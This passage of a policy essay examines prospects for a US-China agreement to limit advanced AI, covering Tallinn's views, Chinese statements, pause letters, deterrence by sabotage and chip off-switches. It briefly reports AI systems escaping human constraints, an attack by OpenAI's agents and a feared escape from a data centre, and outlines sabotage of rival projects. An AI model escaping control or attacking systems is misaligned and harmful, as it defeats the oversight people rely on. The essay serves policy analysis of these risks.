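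The journal's website repeated the warning on November 27. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), on the practical challenges facing global AI governance, adds that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that no country can handle the risks alone. It also objects that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models, leaving developing countries little say in the rules.

Neither *Qiushi* article calls for a slowdown. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟, 2026) had explicitly argued on the same website that refusing to develop AI is never the answer, and that AI should instead be governed faster as development continues. The article still treats loss of control as a real risk, and blames America's market-led approach for the attack by OpenAI's agents. It also objects to countries stretching the idea of national security in AI,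 presumably a reference to American chip controls.

On this record, Beijing might accept rules meant to keep AI under human control, particularly if they came with wider access to the technology. There is much less evidence that it would accept slower development, which is what Tallinn wants.

### Two meetings between Trump and Xi

The two presidents discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, and their governments described the subject differently afterwards. *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson as saying on September 26 that the discussions had been in-depth and that all parties could "seek consensus". On the same day, Trump told reporters that America "is not going to be putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he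 compared fears about AI to hoaxes and said he would rather not cooperate with China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

Yet *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the two governments had also agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with the next session due in November. Trump's remarks did not mention this agreement.

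They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and this time Trump sounded more willing. The next day he said that he and Xi agreed on "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved whenever AI is used in military decisions. Beijing published only a brief account, which jacquesthibs notes adds little. Beijing may have agreed to less than Trump thought, or it may just publish less. Nobody outside the talks could say what the guardrails were.

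### Why the words might be cheap

Sceptics can say that China loses nothing by asking for restraint while it is behind, because America would give up more if both countries slowed down. By the same reasoning, Trump's refusal is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since he said he refused because America is ahead.

Chinese warnings grew stronger as Chinese models caught up, which would be surprising if being behind were the only reason for them. The *Qiushi* article came out four months after Kimi K3 had embarrassed the American labs. This is only slight evidence that the warnings were sincere, because China was still some months behind on most measures and the article appeared days before Xi was due to meet Trump, when a reasonable tone was useful.

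A better objection is that people in China do not act frightened. Alibaba publicly embraced the goal of superintelligence in 2025, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told a state-backed forum of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Her team could already see a workable path to it, according to Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026). Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Tallinn fears self-improving AI more than almost anything else, but Chinese lab leaders are discussing it in front of officials as a business opportunity.

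But American companies that say they are terrified do the same. Anthropic has asked for a slowdown but is still building AI. Tallinn argues that competition forces frightened companies to keep going. If so, what Chinese labs do during a race is poor evidence of what Beijing would agree to if the race could end.

The people who don't believe in the danger at all are harder to explain away. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argued this autumn that huge spending on AI has barely raised productivity outside the technology industry. A government that listened to him might readily sign a treaty against superintelligence because it would expect to give up nothing, then lose interest in keeping the treaty once the technology began to work.

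China distrusts the United States too. In May, while Trump was meeting Xi, Anthropic published its paper warning that Chinese labs could narrow the gap to a few months. According to Fudan University's account of that week, Trump had announced that China could buy certain chips, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio then said it would be "dumb" to sell America's cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably wonder whether Trump or Rubio spoke for the United States.

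Tallinn has not answered the sceptics in detail, but it follows from his position that a proposal might settle whether China is sincere, while more speeches won't. American negotiators could ask for something that an insincere government would hate to give, such as a halt to fully automated AI research while China's labs are still catching up. A refusal or a counter-offer would be informative. Acceptance would prove less, because China might agree and then cheat. America would not have to slow down to ask.

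## How limits between countries might work

China might agree to a halt and then cheat, so an agreement would need a way to catch cheating, and America would have to accept the same checks. Tallinn thinks countries could manage this, mainly because people have held back dangerous technologies before and because frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide.

### Nuclear weapons and human cloning

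In April 2026, Tallinn gave Manifold two examples of people limiting a technology. He said it is easy to imagine profitable companies cloning people, but "we just didn't do it". He also said that about ninety years ago the physicist Leo Szilard thought nuclear physics was leading the world to grief, but humanity "muddled through", which Tallinn attributed to efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

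He conceded that cloning was in some ways an easier case. A country that bans human cloning gives up almost nothing to its rivals, because clones would take twenty years to grow up and no army wants them. AI, by contrast, offers military power and already attracts about a trillion dollars a year.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) has a longer list of paused technologies in a footnote. It adds eugenics, changes to human genes that children would inherit, and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Some of those pauses were broken or lifted. A Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, and the United States stopped funding some gain-of-function work in 2014 and resumed in 2017.

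Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because governments badly wanted them. Countries were fairly successful at keeping the bomb from spreading, but for decades they did very badly at limiting the arsenals of those who already had it. Tallinn cites the success at stopping the spread, but America and China are in the position of the countries that already had the bomb.

Hsu pressed this point in 2024. By his account, the nuclear powers talked about putting bombs in orbit and building cobalt bombs that could destroy all life on earth, and they kept going even after their tests killed Pacific islanders. The race slowed only when they decided talks were in their own interest, and politicians find the danger from AI much harder to picture than a radioactive island.

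"I don't think I have very easy answers," Tallinn told Manifold. But he thought the trend was positive, because ChatGPT had made it much easier to find politicians who understood the problem. He expected new AI releases to "eat into our runway as a civilization" but also to strengthen people's resolve to do something.

Events since then partly support him. People outside the United States contacted him because of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the attack by OpenAI's agents helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. But governments may find the resolve too late. The AI that finally convinces all of them might be one they can't stop, whereas a nuclear test frightened people without ending the world. Tallinn's hope therefore depends on a frightening but survivable accident happening first. In 2024 he thought the most plausible one was an AI hacking its way out of the data centre where it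 was being trained.

Nuclear history also counts against Tallinn's warning to Palladium in 2019 that an arms race between states would rule out proper coordination. America and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, during an arms race. Each accepted tight limits on its missile defences, so that neither could expect to attack and escape retaliation.

Tallinn now argues for coordination with China during an open contest, so he has presumably softened that view. Even in 2019, he mentioned the *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which an outside threat pushes the world's nations together, and said that a perceived threat to all of civilisation would be a strong incentive to cooperate. But the 1972 treaty came 27 years after the first atomic bombs, and Tallinn thinks advanced AI is probably years rather than decades away.

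### Two letters and a UN committee

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. By early May, 27,565 people had signed the letter, including Tallinn, Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Of the prominent signatories the institute lists, only Zeng Yi worked in mainland China.

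No leading lab paused. The letter had addressed the labs first and governments only as a fallback. Tallinn later said the six-month term was partly meant to show that a pause needs governments, which makes the outcome sound like a success, but the reason he gave in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* fits the letter better. He said the labs, even competing ones, had sensible discussions about the need to coordinate but never settled "when".

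The Future of Life Institute's second letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with no fixed end date. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Almost 65,000 people signed within weeks, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the number has since passed 71,000. Signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

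Two of the Chinese signatories are more prominent in China than most of the Western celebrities are in AI. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. China Daily published an English version of an interview in which Zeng discussed the call with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. So the idea of a ban has reached China's scientific establishment and its official press, although neither can commit the government to one.

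The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or which country's public has to consent, so negotiators would have to settle both. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but it surveyed only Americans. Russell, who signed again, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety.

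A ban on superintelligence itself would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent before building it. A treaty would need an earlier limit that inspectors could measure, such as a cap on the compute used in training. The 2023 letter set a rough limit of this kind at GPT-4, though newer models soon made it obsolete.

Tallinn has also worked on limits through the United Nations. In 2024 he told Hsu that he sat on its high-level advisory body on AI, adding "we'll see what happens there". In its final report that September, the body recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a small AI office inside the UN and help for poorer countries. It did not recommend an agency with inspectors, though it thought one might become necessary. These proposals would help governments learn about AI but would not slow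 its development. Tallinn was one of 39 members, so the report is only weak evidence of what he wants.

### Who would push for a treaty

In April 2026 an interviewer asked Tallinn about MIRI's campaign for an international treaty and what he thought would be best. He did not endorse a particular text, and repeated his point that people abroad do not yet grasp the danger. He would like the world to slow down a lot and use the AI tools it already has.

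Tallinn's answer treats ignorance as the main obstacle, which is only half convincing, because a government that understood the danger might still refuse to sign an agreement if it expected others to cheat. His answer is better at explaining why serious negotiations haven't begun than how they would succeed.

He places some hope in countries other than America and China, which he says have "latent bargaining power". He did not explain how they would use it, but he mentioned that the war in Iran had disrupted plans for data centres in the Middle East and, from what he had heard, the energy supplies that chip manufacturing needs. The AI race depends on many places outside America and China. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The governments concerned could, in principle, make sales conditional on safety rules.

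Using that power would hurt the countries that have it, particularly Taiwan, which relies on American protection against China. Countries that began to take AI seriously might also decide to build more of it themselves. Tallinn's comparison with Denmark's alarm over Greenland assumes that these countries would see the race as the threat, rather than their own late start.

### Deterrence by sabotage

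*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a well-known alternative that relies on threats. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published the paper two months after Wang's newspaper advertisement about winning the AI war.

They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want exactly the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. They argue that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", since each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would continue its own work. Without a threat of force, some states would break the treaty.

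*Superintelligence Strategy* is equally critical of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It argues that satellites would spot the site, and that China would not wait for the United States either to dominate it or to lose control of the AI. Wang had helped to popularise the claim that the two countries are in an AI race, but here he argues against the most ambitious form of that race.

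They largely agree with Tallinn about loss of control. They write that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people start fully automated AI research at full speed with today's safeguards. They contrast the risks that rival governments might accept with a story that, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is over thirty thousand times Compton's limit.

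Their alternative is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose China sees an American project approaching superintelligence. China would be in danger from the AI if the Americans lost control of it, and in danger from the Americans if they kept control. China therefore has a reason to disable the project, and America would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one. Knowing this, neither country should try to build superintelligence.

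A country could start by spying on a rival's AI projects, then secretly sabotage them, for example by corrupting a model's training data. It could next launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Building a data centre underground would protect it from missiles but could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still damage it.

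A threat of sabotage addresses a weakness in Tallinn's case, because it might restrain even a government that was sure it could stay in control.

But the threat works only if a rival notices the project in time and can tell it apart from ordinary business. Automated AI research is more likely to grow gradually in data centres that also serve paying customers than in a secret desert compound, which would be conspicuous. Tallinn's story of a company that replaces its staff one job at a time describes a similarly gradual change. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a person. Even if that made overall progress only ten times faster, a rival that took three months to notice would have missed as much progress as previously took two and a half years.

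Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could also start a war. In 2019, when Palladium raised the possibility of assassinations and terrorism over AI, Tallinn said it would be "super unfortunate" and quoted a colleague at Cambridge who called killing people "cheating".

Neither side looks deterred, although Hendrycks and his colleagues describe this deterrence as the default. Chinese lab leaders discuss self-improving AI in front of officials, and Trump says America will not slow down. Someone may be sabotaging AI projects in secret, but according to the paper, deterrence works only if each side knows the other is ready to attack.

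The plan also has two less dramatic parts. One is to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, with governments tracking chips as they track enriched uranium. The authors think China might cooperate, since America helped Russia secure its nuclear material out of self-interest after the Soviet collapse. The other is to compete through domestic chip and drone factories, which is more in line with Wang's earlier message. Neither part would stop the two superpowers from building frontier AI.

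A treaty needs governments that want limits and can check on each other. Deterrence can start even if governments don't all want limits, but it needs good spies, workable sabotage and leaders who don't panic. Hendrycks and his colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They want rivals to make it safer through inspections and joint off-switches, so their plan eventually needs much of the same technology as a treaty.

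### Counting chips and switching them off

Tallinn's proposals for checking compliance begin with compute. He said in 2019 that algorithms are very hard to regulate and it is hard to see what a computer is running, but satellites can observe large collections of processors and the energy they use. Governments could then regulate compute as they regulate nuclear material. He wanted them to prepare for this but added, "I'm not saying that we should regulate it right now."

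Compute is a useful but imperfect measure of a model's abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. But Chinese labs have stayed close to the American ones with less compute, so a limit on chips might have to tighten as developers learned to use them more efficiently. It would also do little about existing models. Tallinn said in 2024 that minds comparable to a human's could already fit on a USB stick.

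By 2024 he wanted developers to train frontier AI only in certified data centres, where inspectors had confirmed that certain safeguards would hold throughout training. He also wanted limits on how fast AI systems run. Rival countries could let each other's inspectors into certified sites and treat any large uncertified site as a violation.

The safeguard he described most fully is an off-switch. Biologists sometimes engineer an organism to depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, so that it dies if it escapes the laboratory. Tallinn proposed doing the same with AI chips:

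1. A secure part of each chip expects a steady supply of signed tokens, which are digital permissions that outsiders can't forge.
2. An authority issues the tokens for as long as everything seems to be in order.
3. If the tokens stop coming, the secure part shuts down the rest of the chip.

He called this "totally implementable" but admitted it was only a high-level sketch, and he wasn't sure whether graphics chips had the secure component it requires. *Superintelligence Strategy* says Nvidia's H100 chips already have related security features, and suggests adding regular permissions by updating the chips' built-in software. Chips could also report their rough location or refuse to join large clusters without approval. The paper presents these measures as a way to reduce smuggling and does not promise perfect security.

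Tallinn was mainly thinking about stopping a runaway AI. For rival countries, the difficult question is who signs the tokens. If Washington signed them, it could shut down Chinese data centres in a trade dispute. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over similar fears that the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or disabled remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches.

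A joint switch would be fairer. Every chip could require one token from each government, so that either could stop training in both countries without using missiles. Either could also use the switch to cripple the other's economy, so it would probably have to cover only the chips in the largest training clusters and exclude those used by hospitals and banks. Chips that China made for itself would need the same lock, and inspectors would have to check that nobody had removed it.

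Nuclear treaties were easier to verify than limits on AI would be. The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns on the effects of technology, points to the roughly 300 monitoring stations that support the ban on nuclear tests. They can detect an underground explosion from far away, so countries don't have to rely on each other's assurances. Training an AI system produces no comparable signal. Satellite images may reveal a data centre and roughly how much power it uses, but a cluster training a forbidden model can look much like one answering customers' questions.

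Verification is still the main gap in 2026. Hsu said in April that it isn't easy to audit what data centres are running. One possible solution is to let an AI inspect the code on site and report only whether the facility is following the rules, so that neither side learns the other's secrets. Hendrycks and his colleagues called this "speculative but increasingly plausible" in 2025. Both countries would have to trust the inspecting AI, which would be difficult because they are negotiating out of distrust of AI.

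Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in November but published no method of checking them. Governments could begin with what they can already observe, by declaring their largest data centres and allowing visits. That would expose a large secret site more readily than a forbidden experiment at a declared one. Off-switches in chips would take longer to introduce because owners replace their chips gradually. Inspectors would have to track down the older chips or monitor them until they wore out.
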